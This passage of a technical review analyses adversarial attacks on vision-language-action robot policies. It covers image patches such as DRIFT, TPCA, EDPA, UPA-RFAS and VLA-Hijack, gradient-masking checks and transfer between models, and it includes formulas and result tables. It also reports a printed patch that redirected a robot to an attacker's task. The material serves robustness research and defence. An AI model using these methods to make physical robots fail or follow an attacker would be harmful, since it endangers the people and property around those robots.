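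In the obstacle example, the draws that end on the left and those that end on the right could form two such groups. But the image experiments give little reason to expect a large effect. Kassis and colleagues found that, with corrected gradients and a majority vote, the selective attack left DiffPure at 38.28% and plain averaging left it at 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP, plain averaging was stronger, leaving 16.8%, compared with 25.39% for the selective attack.

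They reached a similar conclusion about attacks that add a loss at intermediate denoising steps. *DiffAttack* had reported that spreading these losses evenly over the steps works better than placing them only at the start or the end. With corrected gradients on larger photographs, however, the plain attack on the final output was stronger, leaving a robust accuracy of 32.81%, compared with 42.21% for the attack with intermediate losses. If intermediate losses seem to work better against a robot policy, the reason could therefore be a poor gradient in the final-output attack, so the comparison needs a well-built version of that attack.

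### Warning signs and the checks on robot policies

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of masking:

- One large update does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds harmful inputs that the gradient search misses.
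- A larger budget does not increase the damage.

Evaluators also restart the search from several random points, because a single search can get stuck. They caution that the list may miss some cases.

Attacks through the logits of token heads pass the reported checks. On three tasks, ten updates harmed OpenVLA more than one did. A patch of random noise had little effect, and larger attack budgets froze SpatialVLA more often.

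Chen and colleagues' attack on small diffusion policies also grew stronger with more updates, and random noise again had little effect. Their one-step loss worked better than the endpoint loss, but both attacks updated the image the same number of times, so this result is not the first warning sign.

Pan and colleagues provide the fullest set of checks on a flow-matching VLA policy. Their attacks on π0.5 did more damage as the budget rose from 1/255 to 3/255. Attacks with three updates had almost no effect, even at higher budgets, but 40 updates made most tasks fail. Random noise of the same strength had no effect. The researchers did not use restarts or compare their attacks with ones transferred from another policy. These omissions matter little at 3/255, where nearly every task failed, but at 1/255 most tasks still succeeded, and restarts might have found stronger attacks.

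They also tried an attack with the same endpoint objective and an added penalty on the total size of the change. It caused no task failures at 3/255 because the penalty kept the change too small. A team that had run only this attack could have concluded that π0.5 was robust.

Gradient masking cannot explain every result in favour of denoising heads. Guo and colleagues produced most of their disturbances without using gradients, and π0 still had an advantage over OpenVLA on those.

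## Attacks designed for flow-matching policies

Two attacks published in 2026 use the velocity field of a flow-matching policy directly. DRIFT, by Tae and Lee, measures the velocity at the first denoising step only. The Tau-Path Coupled Attack (TPCA), by Pan and colleagues, measures it at every step and adds the result to an endpoint loss. Both can make π0.5 fail almost every time, but their results seem to support opposite conclusions about how many denoising steps to attack.

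### DRIFT: a patch computed at the first step

DRIFT is a universal patch that covers part of the gripper in the wrist camera's image. It leaves the third-person image, the instruction and the robot's position readings unchanged. The attacker maximises the velocity loss at step 0 alone. For an ideal flow-matching head, this loss equals the squared shift in the average action, regardless of the noise sample. The search starts from a plain grey patch rather than the clean image, where the gradient is zero.

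Tae and Lee computed each patch on images from LIBERO's Spatial suite and tested it on all four suites, with 400 episodes per patch. They repeated this with three random seeds for each attack. The policies used their normal ten denoising steps.

The evaluation of DRIFT compared it with a patch of random pixels and two older attacks, UADA and EDPA, which received the same number of updates and the same images as DRIFT. UADA's original loss, which depends on OpenVLA's action intervals, was replaced with an endpoint loss differentiated through all ten denoising steps. EDPA attacks the image encoder and does not use the denoising steps. It pushes the encoder's representation of each part of the image away from the clean one and disrupts its match with the instruction.

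The table gives averages over the four suites. The drop in success is relative to the clean success rate, which was 95.0% for π0 and 97.3% for π0.5.

| Policy | Attack | Patch width (pixels) | Relative drop in success | Action discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | random pixels | 32 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| π0 | UADA, ported | 32 | 13.2% | 4.3% |
| π0 | EDPA, ported | 64 | 25.3% | 5.4% |
| π0 | DRIFT | 32 | 99.8% | 8.5% |
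| π0.5 | random pixels | 64 | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| π0.5 | UADA, ported | 64 | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| π0.5 | EDPA, ported | 64 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| π0.5 | DRIFT | 64 | 99.3% | 20.0% |

EDPA uses a larger patch on π0 because a 32-pixel patch had no effect. DRIFT worked almost as well on the three unseen suites as on Spatial, and leaving the third-person image clean did not protect either policy. Tae and Lee needed a patch with four times the area, about 8% of the wrist image, to break π0.5. The two policies have the same kind of action head, so something else must explain that difference.

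### How the robot fails

In all five recorded episodes on π0, the patch made the gripper close within the first seven control steps, after 3.8 steps on average, whereas the undisturbed policy closed it at around step 46. The policy predicts a new chunk every five steps, so the premature closing occurred in the first or second chunk. The arm still travelled 40.6 centimetres on average, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres.

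The gripper's early closing helps explain how an action discrepancy of only 8.5% can make nearly every task fail. The measure averages over the seven numbers in an action, so a patch that fully reversed the gripper command and left the other six numbers alone would produce a discrepancy of one seventh, or 14.3%. The ported UADA patches moved π0's actions about half as far as DRIFT did but caused only about an eighth as many failures. On π0.5, DRIFT's discrepancy of 20.0% is more than the gripper alone could produce, so the patch must also have changed other parts of the movement.

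Tae and Lee also examined π0's attention weights during one task. These weights determine how strongly the network draws on each part of its input. In the first three steps of a failed episode, the patch area received 28 to 33% of the weight linking the word "bowl" to the wrist image, compared with 1.7% without the patch. The weights belong to the backbone, the main network that processes the image before the action expert starts denoising. The attacker computed the patch through the velocity field, but the patch also disturbed this backbone, which is of the kind π0-FAST uses too.

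### Colour limits, compression and transfer

DRIFT's main tests placed no limit on the patch's colours. When Tae and Lee allowed each colour value to move only 0.05 from its starting value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch broke at most 8.2% of solvable tasks. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported that π0 was robust, but at 0.1 the patch broke 97%. A greyscale patch needed about twice as much allowed change but eventually reached 100%.

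JPEG compression weakened the patch considerably. JPEG discards much of the fine detail in each small block of a picture, and discards more at lower quality settings. At settings of 75 and above, DRIFT still broke 75 to 100% of solvable tasks on Spatial and Object. Once the setting fell to about 50 or 60, DRIFT broke at most 12% on Spatial, Goal and Object. On Long, 16 to 21% of solvable tasks still failed under the strongest compression. The policies kept a clean success rate of 71 to 100%, so compression alone cannot explain the patch's smaller effect.

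An adaptive attacker can include JPEG compression when computing the patch. At quality 50, this raised DRIFT's relative drop in success from 2% to 28.7%. JPEG rounds numbers, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute for the rounding, as with argmax, and a better substitute might restore more of the attack's effect. The test shows that compression hinders this particular patch, but it does not establish an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

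The sensitivity to compression also raises the question of whether a printed patch would work, since a printer and a moving camera would blur fine detail too. Tae and Lee describe DRIFT as a sticker two to three centimetres wide, but in their tests software pasted it into the wrist-camera image at the same pixels each time.

A patch computed on one of the two policies had little effect on the other. Patches computed on π0 made π0.5 fail 0.4% of solvable tasks at 32 pixels and 8.9% at 64 pixels, barely more than the 6.5% for a 64-pixel patch of random pixels. A 64-pixel patch computed on π0.5 made π0 fail 24.7%. Tae and Lee did not test random pixels of that size on π0, so part of this effect may come from the patch covering the gripper.

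### Why more steps weakened the patch

Tae and Lee first computed patches on π0 using one denoising step at a time. A patch computed at any step from 0 to 5 caused almost every task to fail, while patches from steps 6 to 9 had almost no effect. They chose step 0 because it takes the least computation to reach and leaves the most steps for an error to grow.

They then added up the velocity loss over the first *M* steps, expecting a stronger attack, and got a weaker one. Their explanation is gradient conflict. Each step contributes its own gradient for the patch, and these gradients can point in different directions. The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Between the first and last steps it was about −0.35. To measure how much of the total survives when the gradients $g_k$ are added, they used the ratio

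$$R = \frac{\lVert \sum_k g_k \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert g_k \rVert}$$

A further test used PCGrad, a method developed for training one network on several tasks. When two gradients have a negative cosine similarity, PCGrad removes the part of each that points against the other. The table shows the relative drop in success on π0. The second column comes from the main experiment and the others from a separate test in the supplement.

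| Steps in the loss | Main experiment | Separate test, plain sum | Separate test, PCGrad | *R* before and after PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | – | – | – |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92% | 100% | 0.94, 0.99 |
| 5 | 79.7% | 77% | 100% | 0.88, 0.97 |
| 10 | – | 14.9% | 30.9% | 0.45, 0.74 |

The attack loses much of its strength with ten steps, which fits the explanation. The results for three steps fit less well. Their gradients cancel only slightly (*R* = 0.94), yet the attack lost 22 points in the main experiment. Its results also varied widely between seeds, averaging 59.4% with a standard deviation of 27.7 on the Goal suite. Some of the loss may come from searches that got stuck.

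The ratio *R* is also an awkward measure for sign-based attacks, because the gradient's length does not affect the update. Cancellation weakens the attack when it changes the gradient's direction, or when it leaves so little gradient that random variation between pictures determines the sign.

PCGrad's success could mean that the steps' gradients had cancelled each other, that some had dominated the sum, or both. For two gradients of equal length, PCGrad makes their sum longer but does not change its direction, so the sign update stays the same. PCGrad matters when one gradient is much longer. With lengths of 1 and 5 and a cosine of −0.35, it raises the shorter gradient's contribution to the sum from a fifth of the longer one's to about half.

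The gradients need not conflict in flow matching. If every demonstrator made the same movement μ, the ideal velocity would be μ − ε at every step along the path. A manipulated image would then change all ten velocities by the same amount, so their gradients would be identical.

In a real network, a late step may partly correct earlier steps. At the last of ten steps, the ideal velocity for a single movement is 10(μ − *A*). Suppose a patch shifts μ by 0.4. If the earlier steps have moved the action by 0.36, the last velocity changes by 0.4, but if they have moved it by 0.39, the last velocity changes by only 0.1. In this example, a patch that produces stronger early errors lowers the loss at the last step, so the two objectives conflict. Tae and Lee did not test what causes the conflict.

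The paper contrasts its result with *FlowHijack*, a backdoor attack that retrains the policy and needs a wide range of early steps. Both findings can be true because changing the weights is a different optimization problem from changing a patch.

### TPCA: a new perturbation at every query

TPCA is a per-frame attack that makes 40 updates at every query. Pan and colleagues ran π0.5 with five flow steps instead of ten. Leaving out smaller terms, the attacker maximises

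$$L_{TPCA} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{h=1}^{5}\lVert A'_h - A_h\rVert + w\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\lVert v'_k - v_k\rVert$$

The first sum covers the five actions the robot executes before the next query, where *A* denotes the clean actions and *A'* the attacked ones. The second sum covers the velocities at the five flow steps. The weight *w* rises from 0.24 towards 0.60 as the action moves further from its clean value, so that the attack concentrates on the executed movement first.

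Pan and colleagues also tested a version with *w* set to zero and everything else the same. The table compares the two versions. Here the drop is the clean success rate minus the success rate under attack, without the division that Tae and Lee use. The action shift is the average distance between the clean and attacked actions.

| Task in Spatial | Budget | Drop, endpoint only | Drop, with velocity | Shift, endpoint only | Shift, with velocity |
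|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1/255 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1/255 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1/255 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The velocity term moved the action further in every condition, but it clearly affected task success in only some of them. At 3/255 on task 1, the attack made nearly every episode fail with or without it, so the extra movement could cause few additional failures. At 1/255 on the other two tasks, the extra movement was too small to matter.

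The most striking difference, a drop of 0.38 against one of 0.17, rests on few episodes. The paper reports three episodes per seed, but its results for individual seeds are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five. With five episodes on each of eight seeds, the drops would correspond to 15 and 7 lost episodes out of 40. The version with the velocity term did better on six seeds and equally well on the other two, so its advantage is probably real, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

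π0.5 is probably less fragile in general than its near-total failure on task 1 at 3/255 suggests. Pan and colleagues chose task 1 partly because their baseline attack had a clear effect on it. On tasks 2 and 3, which they tested only at the two smaller budgets, π0.5 kept at least half of its clean success rate at 2/255.

Runs with only three updates produced a drop of about 0.07, even with the velocity term. Each update moves a colour value by 0.007, or about 1.8/255, so three updates can change it by more than 5/255. The small drop is therefore better evidence that the search ended too early than that π0.5 can withstand changes of this size.

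### Reconciling one step with all steps

The two attacks differ in almost every respect.

| | DRIFT | TPCA |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | one patch for all scenes | whole picture, recomputed at each query |
| Colour limit | none in the main tests | 1/255 to 3/255 |
| Policies | π0 and π0.5 | π0.5 |
| Denoising steps in the policy | 10 | 5 |
| Steps in the velocity loss | the first | all |
| Endpoint loss | no | yes |
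| Updates | 500 in advance | 40 at each query |
| Tasks tested | 40 | 3 |

Their conclusions about steps also come from different comparisons. Tae and Lee compared the velocity at one step with the velocity at several, without an endpoint loss. Pan and colleagues compared an endpoint loss with an endpoint loss plus the velocity at every step, and did not try the first step alone. Both results are consistent with velocities helping an attacker, but a plain sum over ten steps being a poor way to use them on a universal patch.

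The kind of perturbation could also matter. A per-frame perturbation has to work on one picture, while a universal patch has to work on hundreds. Different steps may favour similar changes to one picture but different changes across the whole set. The number of steps may also contribute, because with five steps the last one starts at τ = 0.8, whereas the conflict of −0.35 involves a step that starts at τ = 0.9.

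Pan and colleagues' measurements suggest that the velocity errors under TPCA mostly added up. If the clean and attacked runs start from the same noise, the shift in the final action equals the average of the velocity shifts, and it is as large as their average size only if they all point the same way. At 3/255, the action shift was 1.91 and the average size of the velocity shifts was 1.98. If the two measures cover the same actions, the errors at the five steps were almost parallel. At 1/255, the figures were 0.48 and 0.64, so more of the error cancelled.

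A third attack, TRACO, gives little support to either rule. It uses a fixed perturbation of up to 8/255 to make the robot carry out the attacker's task. Ye and colleagues tried different denoising times on a policy called PI, which follows π0's design but has a different vision-language backbone. At each chosen time, the attack pulls the velocity towards the one the policy computes from the clean image and the attacker's instruction.

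| Times used in the loss | Attacker's task completed, scenes used to build the attack | Attacker's task completed, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| 0.50 | 92.4% | 84.4% |
| 0.75 | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| 0.25 and 0.50 | 87.2% | 78.4% |
| 0.50 and 0.75 | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 | 89.2% | 79.6% |

Each percentage comes from 250 episodes, so small differences may be due to chance. But using time 0.75 alone worked well, whereas DRIFT-style patches computed at steps 6 to 9 of ten almost always failed. One explanation is that DRIFT pushes the velocity away from its clean value in any direction, and a late velocity can change without producing a very different movement. TRACO instead pulls the velocity towards a value that belongs to another complete movement, which leaves less room for harmless changes. TRACO also holds the noisy actions fixed during each set of updates,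 so no gradient passes back through earlier steps.

Ye and colleagues' results rule out the idea that only the early steps of a flow-matching policy are open to attack. DRIFT's choice could still be best for a universal patch, because they did not test time 0.

### Poor gradients or poorly chosen losses

Tae and Lee argue that earlier attacks failed because they overlooked the denoising steps. If so, the underlying problem could be gradient masking or a poorly chosen loss. The endpoint results from Pan and colleagues are evidence against gradient masking in π0.5. Their attack had no velocity term in its main objective, yet it lowered success on task 1 by 0.98 at 3/255 and by 0.87 at 2/255.

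The ported UADA is also an endpoint attack, and its average relative drop of 30.5% on π0.5 hides very uneven results. On Spatial, Tae and Lee report an average of 34.7% and a standard deviation of 46.2 over three seeds. Percentages between 0 and 100 can produce those two numbers only if one patch broke essentially every task and the other two broke about 2% each. The same reasoning gives the best patch on each suite:

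| Suite | Reported average and standard deviation | Best of three patches, inferred | Other two patches, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 34.7 ± 46.2% | about 100% | about 2% |
| Goal | 23.3 ± 30.2% | about 66% | about 2% |
| Object | 33.0 ± 47.4% | about 100% | about 0% |
| Long | 31.1 ± 40.1% | about 88% | about 3% |

Each seed produced one patch for all four suites, so the best results probably belong to the same patch. That patch would have broken about 88% of solvable tasks on average across the suites. An attacker who computed three patches and kept the best would therefore have had a strong attack on π0.5, using only a plain endpoint loss. The average across seeds mostly reflects searches that got stuck, a problem that restarting from several random points is meant to catch.

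The endpoint patches remained weak on π0. Judging by the spread on Spatial, the best of the three broke about 34% of solvable tasks. These patches were only 32 pixels wide, but DRIFT reached 100% with the same area, so the choice of loss made a large difference here.

The squared distance in the ported loss could be part of the problem. It rewards movement in any direction, and the best direction may differ between images, while a universal patch needs one pattern that works on all of them. The takeover patches of Yin and colleagues avoided this by pushing the final action along a fixed axis. These patches also worked on flow-matching policies, although the policies were much smaller than π0 and the patches much larger.

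Random starting noise may also make the endpoint loss less reliable than DRIFT's first-step loss, which in the ideal case does not depend on the noise sample. This explanation is weaker for π0.5, because Gao and colleagues found that the starting noise had little effect on its final actions. Running the fixed-direction loss on π0 and π0.5 with several restarts would help separate these causes.

Gradient masking by the denoising steps cannot explain EDPA's failure on π0.5, because EDPA's loss depends only on the vision and language parts of the network and its gradient never passes through those steps. Either the changes EDPA makes to the model's internal representation of the image have little effect on the action, or the rest of the policy compensates for them.

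The evidence on π0.5 therefore suggests that attacks fail more because of unsuitable losses and unreliable searches than because the action head masks the gradient. UADA's low average is still gradient masking in the broad sense, because the policy looks robust when the search fails. But denoising does not make the gradient useless, since attacks using the same type of gradient succeed on single images and with one of three universal patches.

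### Attacks without the target's gradient

Some researchers still think denoising offers protection. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed patches on PaliGemma, the public model from which π0.5 was developed, and tested them on π0.5. The policy succeeded in 92 to 94% of episodes, compared with 94.6% for a random patch. The team suggests that the repeated denoising steps smooth out disturbances before they reach the action.

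DRIFT and TPCA show that perturbations computed on π0.5 itself affect its actions. A patch computed on PaliGemma may be the wrong patch for π0.5, especially since Pang and colleagues note that robot training changed much of the original model. Their result is good evidence that this kind of transfer is difficult, but it does not isolate the effect of the action head.

Attacks can transfer to π0 much better than Tae and Lee's did. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted DRIFT's loss to FastWAM, a policy that combines action generation with a model of how the scene will change. They placed the resulting patch in π0's simulated scene, and π0's success rate fell from 93.00% to 34.75%. A random patch lowered it to 76.25%.

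Liu and colleagues used a patch 25 centimetres square, which lay on the table under an object the robot had to handle and was visible to both cameras. DRIFT's original patch was about a tenth as wide and appeared only in the wrist camera's image. Liu and colleagues also developed a stronger loss, which optimises the patch to change the action expert's internal values just before it produces its output. The effect of one patch computed with that loss depended heavily on position: π0's success rate was 24.25% with the patch under the object, 50.00% with it in the centre of the table, and 72.75% to 77.00% with it near two of the table's corners. The weak transfer between π0 and π0.5 is therefore specific to the patches and policies in that test, not a general limit on velocity losses.

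An attacker can also work without access to the policy's gradients. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) optimized the texture of a sphere with a three-centimetre radius to attack π0 and the diffusion policy RDT. Its method, SPSA, adds a random pattern to the texture and runs the robot, then subtracts the same pattern from the original texture and runs the robot again. The difference between the two losses gives a rough estimate of the gradient for all 49,152 colour values at once.

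The sphere lowered average success by 31.2% to 39.9% on 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Yang and colleagues chose this gradient-free method because they assumed the gradients inside such policies were inaccessible, but Tae and Lee computed them on π0's released weights with a single consumer graphics card. If a gradient-free attack beat a white-box attack under the same conditions, that would be a sign of gradient masking. The sphere did less damage than DRIFT, but the two attacks were tested on different robots and tasks, so the results can't be compared directly.

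### From simulation to a comparison with token heads

At least one attack designed partly for flow-matching heads has worked on a physical robot. Ye and colleagues printed a TRACO patch and fixed it to a wall near a small robot arm, which ran a flow-matching policy called GR00T. The user asked for a toy bee, but the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a watch. It did so in eight of 15 trials, compared with four of 15 for a patch optimized on fixed recordings. Ye and colleagues modelled the viewing angle and the colours of the printer and camera during optimization so that the patch would still work when printed. Tae and Lee did not do this for DRIFT.

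Neither DRIFT nor TPCA shows whether a flow-matching head is harder to attack than a token head, because neither paper tests OpenVLA under the same conditions. OpenVLA failed every episode under UADA in Wang and colleagues' tests, and π0 failed nearly every solvable episode under DRIFT. Both attacks succeeded about as often as they could, so the results don't show which policy is harder to attack. The two patches also differed in size and in the camera view they covered.

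The smaller budgets would be more informative, because π0's failure rate rose sharply between colour limits of 0.05 and 0.1, and π0.5's rose sharply on task 1 between 1/255 and 2/255. A comparison would need to find the corresponding thresholds for a token policy with the same cameras, such as π0-FAST. The attack on that policy would need a loss that suits its tokens and enough restarts to find the strongest patch.

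## Attacks on the image encoder and transfer between action heads

Every policy compared here turns the camera picture into features before its action head computes a movement. An attacker can therefore corrupt the features and ignore the head. With *f* for the image encoder and *h* for the rest of the policy, the clean and attacked actions are

$$A = h(f(x)), \qquad A' = h(f(x+\delta))$$

Suppose a patch makes the image encoder give a bowl on the left the features of a bowl on the right. A token head will then choose tokens for reaching right, and a denoising head will turn its noise into the same wrong movement. The attacker computes the gradient only from the features back to the pixels, so neither argmax nor a chain of denoising steps can interfere with it.

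The drawback is that the attacker maximises the change in the features, which is only a proxy for the change in the movement. Suppose the arm moves by 0.9 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second. A patch that shifts the second feature by 1 moves the arm by 0.1, while a patch that shifts the first by 0.5 moves it by 0.45. An attacker who measures only the distance between features would prefer the patch that moves the arm less.

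### EDPA on three kinds of head

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which needs only the weights of the encoders. The image encoder divides the picture into *N* small squares and computes a feature vector for each, $p_i$ for the clean picture and $p'_i$ for the attacked one. The *M* words of the instruction have vectors $w_j$. EDPA maximises a weighted sum of two losses:

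$$L_{patch} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,\,p'_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(p_i,\,p'_j)/T}}$$

$$L_{align} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

The first loss grows when a square's clean features resemble the attacked features of other squares more than its own, so the encoder's output no longer indicates what is in each part of the image. The constant *T* sets how sharply this loss separates similar squares from dissimilar ones. The second loss grows when the match between squares and words changes, for instance when the square that shows the bowl no longer matches the word "bowl". In the main tests, the first loss had a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

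The patch covered 5% of the image. OpenVLA has one camera and received one patch, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 received a separate patch in each of their two camera views. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, and the last column gives the drop in success relative to the clean success rate.

| Policy | Head | Cameras | No attack | Random patch | EDPA | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
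| OpenVLA | token | 1 | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | 2 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 64% |
| π0 | denoising | 2 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 37% |

EDPA raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 74.7 percentage points, OpenVLA-OFT's by 62.0 and π0's by 31.4. We would expect this order if token heads were the weakest and denoising heads the strongest, but Xu and colleagues attribute it to the cameras and the training data. Their patches came to look like robot arms. They think this suggests that the encoders had overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every third-person training image. OpenVLA-OFT added wrist images only during fine-tuning, whereas π0 had them from the start of its robot training. Because the models differ in both their heads and their training data, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

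A second experiment by the same team does isolate the encoder. They retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to produce similar features for clean and patched images, then put it back without changing the language model or the token head. The failure rate fell from 100% to 65.8% under EDPA, and from 97.4% to 61.4% under UPA, an attack computed through the action tokens. Without an attack, it rose by less than two percentage points. Since only the encoder changed, it accounts for the whole improvement. The defence is only partial, because most attacked episodes still failed.

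EDPA did less damage to π0 when Tae and Lee applied it to the wrist view alone, so its strength seems to depend partly on patching both camera views.

### From OpenVLA to a regression head

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents UPA-RFAS, an attack designed to transfer between policies. The attacker computes the patch on OpenVLA and uses it on policies whose weights are unknown. The main loss pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values. Of two additional losses, one draws the language model's attention to the patch, and another pulls the patch's features towards words such as "put" and "left". Before each round of updates, the attacker looks for a faint change to the whole image that weakens the patch, then improves the patch against the changed image.

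On a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together, the patch reduced success from 98.25% to 5.75%. OpenVLA-OFT has a regression head and no action tokens, so the patch transferred between different kinds of action head. UADA patches, which are optimized with a gradient computed from OpenVLA's action tokens, also transferred, but less effectively, leaving success at 41.25%.

The result depends heavily on how the target was fine-tuned. Lu and colleagues also tested four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each trained on a single suite. UPA-RFAS lowered their average success from 97.0% to 43.5%, a much smaller drop than on the jointly trained version, although all five share the same kind of head and base model.

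Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect transfer. They assume that a fixed matrix *B* roughly converts the source policy's features into the target's, with a leftover error *e*:

$$f_{target}(x) = f_{source}(x)\,B + e(x)$$

If a patch changes the leftover error by at most *E*, the change in the target's features has a lower limit:

$$\lVert\Delta f_{target}\rVert \;\ge\; \sigma_{min}\,\lVert\Delta f_{source}\rVert - E$$

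Here $\sigma_{min}$ is the smallest factor by which *B* can scale a vector. For a source change of 10 and *E* = 2, a $\sigma_{min}$ of 0.5 guarantees a target change of at least 3, while a $\sigma_{min}$ of 0.1 gives a lower limit of −1, which guarantees nothing. A fitted linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, which supports the idea of shared structure, but *E* could still be large. The limit also applies only to features, and the target's action head may respond little to the features that change.

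The ablation tests support the emphasis on features. On the single-suite versions, with a patch computed from real-robot pictures, task success was 61.5% under the full attack and 85.75% when the feature loss was removed. Removing the attention loss, the word loss or the hardening step changed task success by two percentage points or less, a difference that could be due to chance over 400 episodes.

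The same attack had little effect on π0. Its success rate fell from 92.0% to 86.0% with a patch from simulated pictures and to 83.5% with one from real pictures. Those tests had no random patch as a control. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, random patches alone lowered π0's success rate by about five points, so much of the drop under this attack could come from the patch covering part of the scene.

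### Patches that imitate the robot's arm

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their attack suppresses the clean features, most strongly where the encoder's attention is highest, which usually includes the arm. It also makes the adversarial patch resemble an arm by alternately matching it to the features of words such as "robot" and "claw" and to the average features of the real arm.

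The attack was tested on three policies: OpenVLA, which has a token head; UniVLA, which represents movements in a learned code; and CronusVLA, which outputs continuous actions based on several frames. A patch computed on OpenVLA's Spatial version raised UniVLA's average failure rate from 5.1% to 73.6%, but CronusVLA's only from 8.3% to 21.1%. Patches computed on UniVLA raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25.6% to 87.3%.

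CronusVLA's resistance could come from its continuous head or from its use of several frames, and Fu and colleagues do not separate the two. The averages also need caution, because UniVLA's results vary widely between versions that share one head design. With the same patch, the version for the Object suite failed in every episode, while the version for Goal failed in only 25.2%. That gap is wider than the one between UniVLA's average and CronusVLA's.

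Fu and colleagues report a large advantage over older attacks, partly because their baselines were weak. When they ran UADA, one of the older attacks, on the x-axis with patches computed from real pictures and tested in simulation, OpenVLA failed 32.4% of Object episodes and 26.8% of Goal episodes. Wang and colleagues had reported failure rates above 90% for the same kind of transfer.

Researchers disagree about what the arm-like patterns mean. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* confirms that a UADA patch produces robot-like features at its location and changes features across the whole image. Lu and colleagues think the resemblance shows that a patch has overfitted to its source model, and they credit their own patch's transfer to avoiding it. Fu and colleagues think the resemblance is why patches transfer at all.

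Fu and colleagues get only limited support from their test of a plain picture of an arm. The picture raised the failure rate of OpenVLA's Spatial version from 16.0% to 66.2%, but it raised UniVLA's average failure rate only to 10.3%, barely above the 6.9% for random noise. When they removed the suppression loss and kept the imitation, the attack weakened to near the level of the older ones. In both papers, then, the attack's effect comes mostly from pushing features away from their clean values, and imitating an arm seems to add to it.

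### Attacks from the ancestor model

If transfer depends on shared features, an attacker may not need a robot policy. Pang and colleagues computed patches on the public vision-language models that the policies were built on. One of their losses disrupts the visual features just before they enter the language model. The other reduces the match, deeper in the model, between the image's internal representation and words for the target object, its attributes and its position.

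OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from the model Prismatic-7B. A patch optimized on Prismatic with both losses lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68.75% to 33.2% and UniVLA's from 93.08% to 45.95%. Much of that drop occurred even with random, unoptimized patches, which lowered success to 48.98% and 67.55% respectively, because the patches appeared at random positions and could cover objects.

Patches computed on other vision-language models show which shared components matter for transfer. OpenVLA's success rate was 43.78% under patches from LLaVA-1.5, which has the same kind of language model but a different image encoder. It was 48.73% under patches from PaliGemma, which were no more effective than random noise. PaliGemma and OpenVLA both contain a SigLIP encoder, so sharing an encoder family is not enough for transfer. OpenVLA also uses a second encoder, DINOv2, and the two models' further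 training differed.

### Results by source and target

The table shows average success rates on LIBERO for patches computed on one model and used on another. All the patches come from simulated images. The clean and random columns come from the same paper as the attack, and a dash means the paper reports no random patch for that target.

| Source head | Target head | Source and target | Clean | Random patch | Attack | Study |
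|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | token | OpenVLA before and after fine-tuning | 74.7% | 53.3% | 25.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| token | regression | OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 70.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| token | regression | OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT, joint version | 98.3% | – | 5.8% | Lu and colleagues |
| token | regression | OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT, single-suite versions | 97.0% | – | 43.5% | Lu and colleagues |
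| token | latent code | OpenVLA to UniVLA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 26.5% | Fu and colleagues |
| token | continuous | OpenVLA to CronusVLA | 91.8% | 90.5% | 79.0% | Fu and colleagues |
| token | denoising | OpenVLA to π0 | 92.0% | – | 86.0% | Lu and colleagues |
| token | denoising | OpenVLA to π0.5 (UADA) | 96.6% | 94.6% | 87.7% | Pang and colleagues |
| latent code | token | UniVLA to OpenVLA | 74.5% | 68.2% | 12.7% | Fu and colleagues |
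| latent code | continuous | UniVLA to CronusVLA | 91.8% | 90.5% | 82.7% | Fu and colleagues |
| denoising | denoising | π0 before and after fine-tuning | 85.4% | 80.6% | 76.1% | Xu and colleagues |
| denoising | denoising | FastWAM to π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| denoising | regression | FastWAM to OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| none | token | Prismatic to OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% | Pang and colleagues |
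| none | latent code | Prismatic to UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% | Pang and colleagues |
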